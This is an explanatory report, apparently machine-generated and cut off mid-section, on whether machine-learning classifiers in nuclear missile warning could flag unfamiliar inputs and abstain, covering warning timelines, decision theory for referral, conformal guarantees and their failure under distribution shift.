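# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention in automated missile warning

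## How missile warning works and where a classifier could decline to answer

Missile warning means detecting missile launches, judging whether they threaten a country, and telling its leaders in time to act. The United States and Russia built their warning systems during the Cold War around infrared satellites and long-range radars, and both still run them. The warning chain is the series of steps from the first sensor signal to the leader's decision. People make the important judgements in this chain, with a good deal of help from software. Military planners are now considering how much of the sorting to do with machine learning.

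A machine-learning classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, using patterns learned from examples. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so an input that resembles none of the examples still gets a label, often with a high score. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to develop tests for unfamiliar inputs, so that the system can abstain, which means declining to classify an input and referring it to a person or another system. Whether this would make nuclear warning safer depends on how often such tests fail and on what people can do with an abstention when they have only minutes.

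### From the plume to the president

US missile warning starts in orbit, where the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust plume about a minute after launch. Ground stations process the signals, and software joins successive detections into a track, the record of one moving object. According to Knight-Boyle (2025) in *All the King's Weapons*, the data then go to three headquarters: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. A joint crew that includes Canadians also staffs the Missile Warning Center (2022) in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, around the clock.

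A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which later rules may have replaced, describes in some detail what crews do with a track. Hayes (2026) examines the released text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection picks out a launch from background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. Discrimination separates launches that threaten the United States, its forces or its allies from those that do not, and notification passes the result to the command centres. Most launches are ruled out as threats during discrimination because they are tests, space launches or part of other countries' wars. According to Hayes, crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see between six and twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, while in recent wars hundreds have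 flown in a day.

When the crews cannot dismiss a launch, they bring in more people. In the 1980s the first step was a Missile Display Conference, a call between the command posts that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes as a routine response to foreign launches. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that increasingly senior people still join the process until, if necessary, the president does. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably contact the president immediately.

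The time available depends on where the missile starts. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives 30 minutes for missiles from the far side of the planet and 15 for missiles from submarines stationed forward. The steps below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), a minute-by-minute schedule for missiles from the far side of the planet by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent his career studying nuclear command. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction, and the final one assumes that the same steps take as long against a submarine's missiles.

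| Minutes after launch | Step | Minutes left at its end, 30-minute flight | Minutes left at its end, 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume | 29 | 14 |
| 4 | Crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | 26 | 11 |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers | 21 | 6 |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 20 | 5 |
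| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | 15 | 0 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 13 | None |
| 17–22 | The order goes out and launch crews authenticate it | 8 | None |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos | 3 | None |

Real crews would move faster than that against a submarine attack by compressing or skipping steps. A radar facing the right way might also detect the missiles early, since the time of radar detection depends on the launch point, as Knight-Boyle notes. But very little time could be saved. Even for the long flight, Blair estimates that the president would have up to seven minutes to think, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best.

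Russia's chain has the same parts. Satellites report to control centres near Moscow and in the Far East, which pass the processed data to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk, and a ring of ground radars covers the approaches. According to *Early warning*, a page of the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, four satellites of the current type may have been working in January 2026, and reliable detection would probably take ten. The physicist Theodore Postol (2022) argues that these satellites can still detect missiles only against the edge of the Earth's disc, as their Soviet predecessors did, and that against US submarine missiles the Russian leadership would have seven or eight minutes of radar warning, a third to a quarter of what US leaders get. Other specialists think the new satellites can look straight down. Sources also disagree about how fast Moscow would need to act. The Federation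 of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an older account, describes a system ready to obtain release authority within 10 minutes, whereas some historians hold that Soviet planners settled around 1970 on retaliating only after absorbing a strike. A country with that second posture can more easily tolerate a warning system that sometimes declines to answer.

### Two kinds of sensor, two kinds of error

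US practice, called dual phenomenology, is to confirm a satellite report with a physically different kind of sensor. The satellites detect heat from a burning engine, and the radars detect radio echoes from the missile later in its flight. Light that looks like a plume, such as the sunlight on high clouds that set off the Soviet false alarm of 1983, produces no matching radar echo. Likewise, the satellites would detect no heat from a radar fault. A second infrared satellite viewing the same plume from another angle helps determine the missile's path, but the same physical effect could cause false reports from both satellites.

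Requiring both satellites and radars to indicate an attack reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the satellites wrongly indicate an attack on one day in 1,000, and so do the radars, for unrelated reasons. Both will then be wrong on the same day once in a million days. If one piece of faulty software handles both feeds, the errors are no longer independent and this figure no longer holds. If each kind of sensor misses one real attack in 100, a rule that requires both will miss almost two in 100.

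Published accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that an alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's schedule, the president is on the line by minute nine, before the ground radars have detected anything. The 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine may explain the difference, since it allows an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence". Most likely, crews need the second sensor to confirm an attack but can wake the president without it. Knight-Boyle adds that a president under time pressure might order a launch before any radar data arrives.

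Missile warning must avoid two disastrous errors. A false alarm is a report of attack when there is none, and a missed attack is a real one that the chain reports as harmless or does not report at all. The instruction that Hayes analyses lists both as reporting errors, under the names "false report" and "mission failure". According to it, crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero. They adjust it differently for different customers. For troops within range of short-range missiles, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For nuclear attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning, and it repeats the word so often that Hayes wonders whether designs and decisions built on it are delusional.

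An answer of "unfamiliar" can still lead to a missed attack or a false alarm, because the crew has to act on it before time runs out. If they treat it as probably nothing, they will miss an attack that looks strange, and if they assume the worst, they will raise a false alarm over a strange but harmless event.

### What a detector measures

A classifier's training distribution is the population its training examples came from, including the kinds of input in that population and how often each occurs. An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if the training data contained its kind, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from a source or class missing from that data. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs plainly do not. For a classifier of missile plumes, a new missile with an engine much like a known one would be near OOD, and a stream of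 corrupted data would be far OOD.

These lines are hard to draw in missile warning because there are so few examples. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, point out that developers will have to fill the gaps with simulations, which are based on intelligence about foreign missiles and repeat its mistakes. They also give an example of the near case, in which a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. A harder problem is that nobody has recorded a mass nuclear attack, so the event that matters most can enter the training data only as a simulation, and a real attack might not resemble the training data.

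An OOD detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises a flag, which means it returns "unfamiliar" instead of a label. A needless flag is a flag on a familiar input. It differs from a false alarm because it doesn't report an attack. A classifier with such a rule for when to answer is called a selective classifier. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

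In a hypothetical set of 110 tracks, 100 are of kinds that the training data contained, and ten come from a new type of missile. The classifier has no label for the new type, so any answer it gives for those ten is wrong. The engineers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 of the 100 familiar tracks, and the detector flags six of the ten new ones.

| | Answered | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
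| Familiar tracks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar tracks | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All tracks | 99 | 11 | 110 |

There are five needless flags. Coverage is 99 out of 110, or 90%. The standard laboratory measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Here that is four out of ten, or 40%, and lower is better. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "accepted as familiar". A reader used to warning systems will want to read it as a rate of false alarms, and it is nothing of the kind.)

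Selective risk also depends on how many familiar tracks the classifier mislabels. Suppose it mislabels two of the 95 that it answers. With the four new missiles that the detector missed, that makes six errors in 99 answers, about 6%. If the classifier would also have mislabeled one of the five familiar tracks that were flagged needlessly, then without a detector it would have made 13 errors in 110 answers, about 12%. The detector therefore halves the error rate, but the classifier still confidently mislabels four of the ten new missiles.

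AUROC, the other common measure, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten unfamiliar and 100 familiar tracks make 1,000 pairs. Suppose the six flagged unfamiliar tracks outscore all 100 familiar ones, which puts 600 pairs in the right order, and the other four each outscore 60, which adds 240. The AUROC is then 0.84. Even with this respectable score, 40 familiar tracks score higher than the last four unfamiliar ones. A threshold low enough to flag all ten unfamiliar tracks therefore also produces 40 needless flags, and coverage falls to 60 out of 110, or 55%. One track in eleven is unfamiliar in this example, but the share would presumably be far smaller in a real warning centre. FPR95 would then stay the same, but nearly every flag would be needless.

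### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A crew looking at a track on a screen may want to know whether the label is right, whether the input is unlike the classifier's training data, or whether this is an attack. The classifier's confidence score relates to the first question and an OOD detector's score to the second, but neither score is enough to determine whether there is an attack.

If Russia test-fires an old, well-known missile towards its own range, the input is familiar and the label is correct, but there is no attack. If it fires the same missile at North America, the plume looks the same and the label is still correct, but the heading and the political situation behind it are different. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may be good at, from judging whether the launch is a genuine threat, which requires an understanding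 of political and military context that the system may lack. A space rocket of new design is unfamiliar but harmless, and a classifier trained only on missiles will mislabel it. An unfamiliar input can also get a correct label, as when a classifier labels a modified version of a known missile "intercontinental missile".

The most troublesome case is a false alarm in which the input is familiar and the label is plausible. In 1979, a test disk loaded by mistake into NORAD's live system produced a false attack warning. The test data were written to look like an attack, so an out-of-distribution detector trained on simulated attacks would probably not have flagged them.

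### Where a third answer could go

Much of the chain already runs on fixed rules in software. There is less public evidence that it uses machine learning, and Saltini and colleagues say they infer part of their account from official statements and contractors' specifications. They expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, called AI central to modernising nuclear command but insisted that people would keep the final decision on nuclear use.

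The earliest place to use a model is in filtering tracks before a crew sees them. Northrop Grumman has been developing such a filter for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. If a filter can only keep or discard tracks, the crew never sees the ones it discards by mistake. A filter that could also abstain would leave an odd track on the screen, marked as unfamiliar, with the raw sensor data attached. Abstention probably has the fewest drawbacks at this stage, provided that the flags are few enough for someone to look at each one.

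Later in the process, a model could identify the type of missile by comparing its infrared signature with those of earlier launches, a use that Agahi also describes. Misidentifying the type has consequences because the type prompts particular actions at higher levels, and the 2011 instruction lists "event mistyping" as a separate error. If the model abstained, the crew could still report the launch on time, with its location and heading, and leave the type open.

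Sensor fusion, the merging of satellite, radar and other data into a single picture, is the most attractive use and the one that most endangers dual phenomenology. The Space Force's new ground system, FORGE, already processes data from two generations of satellites. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* quotes one of its managers on matching a satellite detection with ground-radar data, and reports that the system is due to support the strategic warning squadron at Buckley by early 2027. Matching two reports leaves both available for inspection, but a model that takes in both feeds and returns a single verdict gives the crew one assessment instead of two, and one bad pattern in that model can spoil the comparison. The Jamestown Foundation sees this danger in China, where it says interest in fused sensor data and optimism about AI screening of false alarms undermine the potential for dual phenomenology.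 A fusion model that could answer "unfamiliar" would be most useful if it then returned the satellite and radar tracks separately so that people could see that they disagree, which is possible only if the software has kept them separate.

A model could also monitor the sensors for readings that suggest a fault. Abstention has a precedent here in the 2011 instruction, which requires a theatre warning unit whose equipment is sending out false data to switch off its own reporting, if necessary, until it has fixed the problem. Everyone on the network knows that the unit has stopped reporting. A flag from a fault detector could trigger the same procedure, but an unnecessary shutdown during a real attack would help the attacker.

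Summarising intelligence for commanders is the hardest case to treat as classification. A language model that writes a summary does not choose from a short list of labels, so "coverage" and "selective risk" need new definitions before anyone can measure them. The political situation may be unfamiliar even when each report looks ordinary. The safest way to abstain is probably to pass on the original reports without a summary, but there is little time to read them.

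At the top of the chain, the crews report no, medium or high confidence. Those are the only options in Blair's schedule, and none of them means "the software has never seen anything like this". "No confidence" comes nearest, but a commander could easily take it to mean that nothing is coming. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the president joining the conference that follows if the system has identified "an attack or an anomalous event", so an event that nobody can explain can already reach the president. The crews would need a phrase for such an event that a tired person on a telephone cannot mistake for yes or no.

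The timing of a flag matters as much as which sensor's track is flagged. In an attack with land-based missiles, a flag on a satellite track at minute two leaves the crew about two minutes to examine the raw data before the first report is due, and radar data will follow. If a radar track is flagged at minute twelve, the president is already deliberating, and there is no third kind of sensor to resolve the doubt. On a 15-minute flight, minute twelve leaves three minutes before impact, less than the five minutes that Falcone and colleagues give as the minimum for a US launch sequence.

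## Decision theory and the cost of declining to answer

A classifier that referred every track to the crew would never mislabel one, but it would be useless. Whether to refer a particular track depends on how likely the classifier is to be wrong and on the consequences of a wrong answer and of a referral. The engineer C. K. Chow found the best rule for balancing errors against referrals while working on machines that read printed characters. If a letter is too smudged to read with confidence, the machine can pass it to a clerk instead of guessing. Chow's first paper on the subject, from 1957, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), already includes a separate channel for rejected characters.

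### Chow's rule with equal and unequal costs

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejection. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c. If the most likely label is right with probability q, answering has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the machine should reject when q is below 1 − c. With only two labels, and p as the probability of one of them, this means rejecting when p is between c and 1 − c, the form given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). At c = 0.2, the machine rejects when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is above 0.5, it never rejects, because even a random guess between the two labels has an expected loss of only 0.5.

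In missile warning, false alarms and missed attacks cause different losses. Let p be the probability that a track belongs to an attack, and let C_F, C_M and R be the losses from a false alarm, a missed attack and a referral, all measured relative to a correct report.

| Action | Cost if there is an attack | Cost if there is none | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an attack | 0 | C_F | (1 − p) × C_F |
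| Report no attack | C_M | 0 | p × C_M |
| Refer to a person | R | R | R |

Let p be the probability of an attack, C_M the cost of missing one, C_F the cost of a false alarm, and R the cost of referral. Referral has a lower expected cost than reporting no attack when R < p × C_M, and a lower expected cost than reporting an attack when R < (1 − p) × C_F. It is therefore best when p lies between R/C_M and 1 − R/C_F. If R/C_M + R/C_F exceeds 1, no value of p meets both conditions, and the classifier should report an attack if p is above C_F/(C_F + C_M) and no attack otherwise.

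The next table shows this calculation with invented losses. In the middle column, a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, and in the last, a false alarm is ten times worse.

| Cost of referral, R | Refer when p is between (C_F = C_M = 1,000) | Refer when p is between (C_F = 10,000, C_M = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.001 and 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.99 |
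| 400 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.96 |
| 600 | Never | 0.6 and 0.94 |

R includes the person's errors and any harm from delay, as well as a few minutes of their attention. If the person who receives the track is wrong one time in ten, referral costs at least 100 under the equal costs in the middle column, even if the answer comes instantly. A coin toss would cost 500. R could reach 600, making referral worse than a coin toss, if the person has to guess and the delay does further harm.

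Raising C_F raises the probability at which the classifier may report an attack by itself, but doesn't change the lower limit, below which it may dismiss a track. Only the lower limit applies to filters that discard tracks before a crew sees them, because these filters can't report an attack. Such a filter should discard a track when p is below R/C_M. R is higher for referrals to an overloaded crew, so the same rule makes the filter discard more tracks. With C_M at 1,000, a rise in R from 1 to 100 moves the limit from 0.1% to 10%, so the filter can discard a track with a 9% chance of being part of an attack.

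### Why referral costs more as time runs out

Chow's rule still works if the cost of rejection varies from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in that form. In missile warning, the cost would vary mainly with the time left. Early in a long flight, a crew can still check the raw data and wait for the radars. A late referral uses up some of the few minutes left for the decision, and the crew is more likely to be wrong because it has less time to check. R could plausibly start near the top of the table and end near the bottom.

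Under the rule, the classifier should answer alone once R is high enough, which is also when nobody has time to check its answer. Commanders might well forbid this, at least for reports of attack. That would amount to setting C_F so high that the classifier could never report an attack by itself. R would rise more slowly for a country that plans to retaliate only after absorbing a strike.

The classifier could also wait for more data before it answers or refers. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice in language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. Its rule stops the model as soon as the model's estimated chance of reaching a right answer falls below the value of a fallback, such as asking a human expert. On a set of olympiad problems, one small model got 16% right when it answered everything. When it gave up on 90% of the problems,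 it got 64% of the rest right under this rule and 34% under the older methods. The rule can stop the model too early, because a solution that starts badly sometimes recovers. The paper gives a formula for the value lost when this happens.

In that work the fallback has the same value at every step, but in missile warning its value falls by the minute, so there is more reason to refer early. Waiting for the radar makes sense only if the crew will still have time to act if the radar and the satellites disagree.

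### When the probability itself is wrong

All of this assumes that p is right. In practice the classifier estimates p from its training data, and the estimate can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar input. Suppose that a new kind of missile produces a track with a true p of 0.5, but the classifier estimates 0.0005. With R = 1 and both errors costing 1,000, the rule dismisses the track because the estimate is below 0.001. Dismissal has an expected cost of 500, whereas a referral would have cost 1. The rule fails because it refers a track only when the classifier's confidence is low.

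The estimate can also be wrong on familiar inputs. A developer who wants enough examples of attacks might train the classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless launches. If a sensor reading is 1,000 times more likely in an attack than otherwise, the classifier will then estimate p at about 0.999. But if only one real track in a million belongs to an attack, the correct value is about 0.001.

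*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) instead sets the range of rejection while training the classifier. For two classes with unequal costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that tries pairs of thresholds on data and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains why this method doesn't need exact probabilities. At c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. With the costs of missile warning, however, the estimate has to be on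 the right side of 0.001, which is much harder to check.

These repairs all use examples of the kinds of object the classifier was trained on. They can correct a classifier that is habitually overconfident about familiar tracks, but there is no reason to expect the same correction to suit a new missile. Chow's 1970 paper also shows that, if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, without knowing any of the right answers. If raising c from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the machine answer another 5% of inputs, then between 1% and 2% of those extra answers must be wrong. A warning centre, which has no record of real attacks to check against, could therefore estimate its errors by counting referrals. But the confidently dismissed missile in the example would add very little to this estimate.

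An OOD detector is meant to solve this problem by referring unfamiliar tracks regardless of the p the classifier assigns them, but results in learning theory show that there are limits to what such detectors can achieve.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

It is also hard to put numbers on C_F and C_M. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask readers to imagine setting the costs for an autopilot that disengages itself, and propose fixing an acceptable error rate instead. They start from a trained classifier f and add a selection function g, which is 1 if the system answers an input x and 0 if it abstains. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two quantities introduced earlier are:

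- Coverage = E[g(x)]
- Selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E is the average over the population the inputs come from. In the earlier example of 110 tracks, coverage was 99/110 and selective risk was 6/99.

The engineers choose a target risk, such as 1%, and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. They also need labelled examples that they did not use to train the classifier. The method then searches for a threshold:

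1. Sort the examples by the classifier's confidence, usually its highest output score.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the examples at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors, or fewer, would occur with a probability of only δ divided by the number of rounds in the search.
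4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system answers more. If not, raise it.
5. Repeat with the middle of the remaining range until the search is finished, and report the final threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 rounds. Each round adds another chance that a lucky sample will give a misleading result, so the method divides δ among the rounds.

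Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on standard collections of photographs with δ at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their network got about 6.5% of the test images wrong when it answered for all of them. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered for 79% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred classes, the network answered for only 21% of the images, even with a looser target of 2%. The error rate stayed below the reported bound in every test.

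The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same population. If a new type of missile appears, the population has changed and the guarantee no longer applies. Even if the population had always included new missiles, the guarantee would not limit how many of them the system mislabels. If one track in 10,000 were of an unfamiliar kind, a system that answered everything could mislabel all of these tracks and add only 0.01 percentage points to its selective risk, so it could still easily meet a target of 1%. The loss also counts every mistake equally, so mistaking one harmless rocket for another counts as much as missing an attack. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of the two kinds of error to future work.

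A system with a valid guarantee may also abstain far more than it needs to. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts inputs strictly in order of how likely the classifier is to be right. If a classifier is right on 90 tracks out of 100, the ideal system could answer 90 without a single error. To answer 95 it would have to include five of the mistakes, and its accuracy would be 90/95, or about 95%. Real systems fall short of this, and the paper divides the shortfall into five parts:

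- noise in the data, which makes some inputs ambiguous for any classifier;
- a model too simple for the task;
- a confidence score that ranks some wrong answers above right ones;
- chance variation in a limited test set;
- practical faults, including imperfect training and a change in the population.

The third part explains why recalibration, a common remedy, does little to reduce the shortfall. This method adjusts a classifier's scores so that answers given with 90% confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time. If the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the system accepts the same inputs at any given coverage and makes the same mistakes. In tests on CIFAR-100, the most widely used form of recalibration made the confidence scores more accurate but hardly reduced the shortfall, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most. Recalibration is still worth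 doing for Chow's rule, because the rule compares p with fixed numbers.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested changed inputs, by corrupting photographs with increasing severity and by running a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. The shortfall grew as the inputs moved further from the training data, and the systems became confidently wrong. This is a problem for a classifier that has to abstain on strange tracks, because its confidence is least informative on those tracks. Their theory doesn't yet cover the two things missile warning needs most, unequal costs and the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs.

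### Guaranteeing a rate of needless flags

An OOD detector needs a different guarantee, since its threshold decides what counts as unfamiliar. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can turn almost any score into a test with a known error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how it works for outliers. The engineers set aside n familiar examples, called the calibration set, and calculate how strange the detector finds each one. For a new input, they count the calibration examples that are at least as strange and calculate

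conformal p-value = (1 + number at least as strange) / (n + 1)

This p-value gives the new input's rank among familiar ones, and is neither the p of Chow's rule nor the probability of an attack. With 999 calibration tracks and a limit of 5%, the detector flags a new track if 49 or fewer calibration tracks are at least as strange, because (1 + 49)/1,000 is 0.05. If the new track is of a familiar kind, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 strangest.

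The argument works for any detector, however poor, as long as the new familiar tracks are exchangeable with the calibration tracks, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change the statistics. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) adds a lower bound, which shows that the rate of needless flags will be close to the limit. At a 5% limit, a crew would therefore get about one needless flag in a quiet shift with 20 launches and about 15 on a day with 300.

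Bates and colleagues point out that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A warning centre has only one set, and the true rate for that set may be higher. With 99 calibration tracks and a limit of 5%, roughly one set in ten would give a true rate above 8%. They also give a stricter calculation that holds for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

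It also shows that Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values, raises too many flags when a centre uses it to check whether any track in a raid is unfamiliar. This happens because every track's p-value depends on the same calibration set. When the raid has three times as many tracks as the calibration set, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. A simple correction to the threshold fixes this.

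None of these calculations limits the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. The theory assumes nothing about those inputs, so in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), each outlier may come from a different, arbitrary distribution. With a 5% limit on flagging familiar tracks, a detector that ignores the sensor data and scores every track at random will flag 5% of familiar tracks and 5% of unfamiliar ones. It meets the guarantee but misses 95% of the unfamiliar tracks. The guarantee therefore does not limit the detector's FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses at this 5% limit.

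The SCOPE system shows how much this share can vary. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) describes this conformal detector for nuclear power plant accidents, which was trained and tested on simulations. Its neural network learned four families of accident, including loss of coolant and breaks in the main steam line. The detector scores each stretch of sensor readings by its distance from similar stretches in the training data, and gives the whole accident the highest of those scores. Overlapping stretches therefore don't have to be independent, since only whole accidents have to be exchangeable. The detector's threshold was calibrated on 142 simulated accidents of the familiar kinds, with an extra safety margin in case they were not quite exchangeable with later ones.

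Needless flags stayed within their limits, at 3.8% for a limit of 5% and 6.2% for a limit of 10%. At the 5% limit, SCOPE flagged about 83% of the accidents in the five well-represented unfamiliar families. It flagged almost all the accidents in four of them but only 8.8% in the fifth, moderator dilution, in which the reactor's behaviour changes slowly and stays close to familiar patterns. In another test, the author removed each familiar family from training in turn and treated it as unfamiliar. SCOPE flagged nearly all the accidents from three of the families but only 36% of the steam-line breaks, which resemble another accident in its training data.

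With needless flags limited to 1%, the safety margin required about 222 calibration runs. Only 142 were available, so the calculation set the threshold at infinity and the system flagged nothing. This satisfied the guarantee because there were no needless flags, but the system missed every unfamiliar accident. Without the margin, the same system kept needless flags to 1.0% and caught 63% of the unfamiliar accidents.

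Moderator dilution is the worrying case for missile warning, because a new missile with an engine much like a known one would also stay close to familiar patterns. A warning centre could learn little from SCOPE's good results on the other four families about how many such missiles a detector would catch.

### When the calibration data no longer match

Exchangeability can fail even for familiar inputs. The SCOPE paper lists causes in power plants, including sensors that drift with age, operators who intervene during an accident, and simulations that differ from the real plant. All have close equivalents in missile warning. Satellites age, a new generation joins the old one, and the calibration tracks for an attack have to be simulated. A war would also change the mix of launches. Unlike a power plant, a missile warning system also faces an opponent who chooses what to launch and when, and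 may do so with the system in mind.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how much such a mismatch weakens guarantees on selective risk. They used artificial data, recordings of faulty machines and AI-generated images to compare rules for choosing a threshold. One rule, which they call naive and say is common in practice, picks a threshold at which the error rate in the calibration data is within the limit. The other rules add a statistical safety margin, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, and allow the true error rate to exceed the limit in at most 10% of trials.

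With 200 artificial calibration examples and a limit of 5%, the naive rule exceeded its limit in 49% to 73% of trials. On real data, it did so in up to 68% of trials. The rules with a margin almost never exceeded their limits when the data were exchangeable, with two failures in 3,000 runs on real data, but they often abstained. The detectors for machine sounds were weak, and at limits of 20% or less the certified rules answered almost nothing.

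To test exchangeability, Zhou and Wang split the same data in two ways. A random split mixes all the groups into both the calibration and test sets. A grouped split calibrates on some groups and tests on others, as happens when a detector is used on a type of machine that was missing from its calibration data. The table gives results for artificial data in six groups with an error limit of 10%. The certified rule is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard exact calculation for counts of errors.

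| Split | Certified rule: trials over the limit | Certified rule: coverage | Naive rule: trials over the limit | Naive rule: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 64% | 49% | 80% |
| Grouped | 27% | 62% | 49% | 83% |
| Grouped, strictest threshold | 1% | 2% | 22% | 61% |

The certified rule never failed on the random split, but it failed in 27% of trials on the grouped split, nearly three times the rate it allows. Its coverage hardly changed, so the system gave no sign of the problem. The effect varied on real data. For the images, at a limit of 20%, failures rose from none to 6%, which is still within the allowance. For the machine sounds, at the very loose limit of 40%, failures rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% with three of the four detectors.

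Most of the failures came from a few hard groups. In the sound data, the rule failed in 63% of the grouped trials that had valves in the test set, and in none of the others. In the image data, it failed every time the test set included images from all three of the hardest generators, and never when it included images from at most one of them. Calibration had averaged over easy and hard groups, so the guarantee held for the mixture but not for each group.

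Zhou and Wang used deliberately simple detectors on two kinds of signal, and better ones would probably answer more inputs within the same limits. But their comparison of splits applies directly to missile warning. If a contractor tests a classifier by dividing recorded tracks at random, every type of missile will appear in both halves and the guarantee will look sound. A fairer test would hold back whole types of missile, whole satellites or whole campaigns, and report results for each separately.

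To repair the guarantee, Zhou and Wang calculated a separate threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest (last row of the table). This reduced the certified rule's failures to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. At 2% coverage, the system would refer 294 of 300 launches in a day to the crew. There is still no formal guarantee for a group that is missing from the calibration data.

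## Learning theory and the meaning of a flag

The guarantees described so far cover inputs that resemble the calibration data. An OOD detector has to learn to recognize inputs that don't, using only familiar examples. This is impossible in general but possible under certain conditions, which missile-warning data may not meet. Even when a detector works, a flag means only that a track is unusual, and the tracks from a first nuclear attack would probably be unusual as well.

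### What a detector has to learn

In the standard version of the problem, all the training examples come from a familiar population. In service, a share α of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar population, and the rest from the familiar one. The detector can wrongly flag a familiar input or wrongly accept an unfamiliar one, so

error rate = (1 − α) × rate of needless flags + α × share of unfamiliar inputs accepted

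In the earlier example of 110 tracks, the five needless flags and four missed missiles give an error rate of 9/110, or 8.2%. Accepting everything, including all ten unfamiliar tracks, would have given 10/110, or 9.1%.

Theorists call out-of-distribution detection learnable if a single method, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate any detector could achieve. The method has to do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar populations in a permitted collection. If the collection includes every conceivable unfamiliar population, the detector has to work against anything an adversary might launch.

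### Why some errors are unavoidable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, proves that no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution readings for every possible pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution populations. The main obstacle is that the two populations can overlap, so some readings could come from either one.

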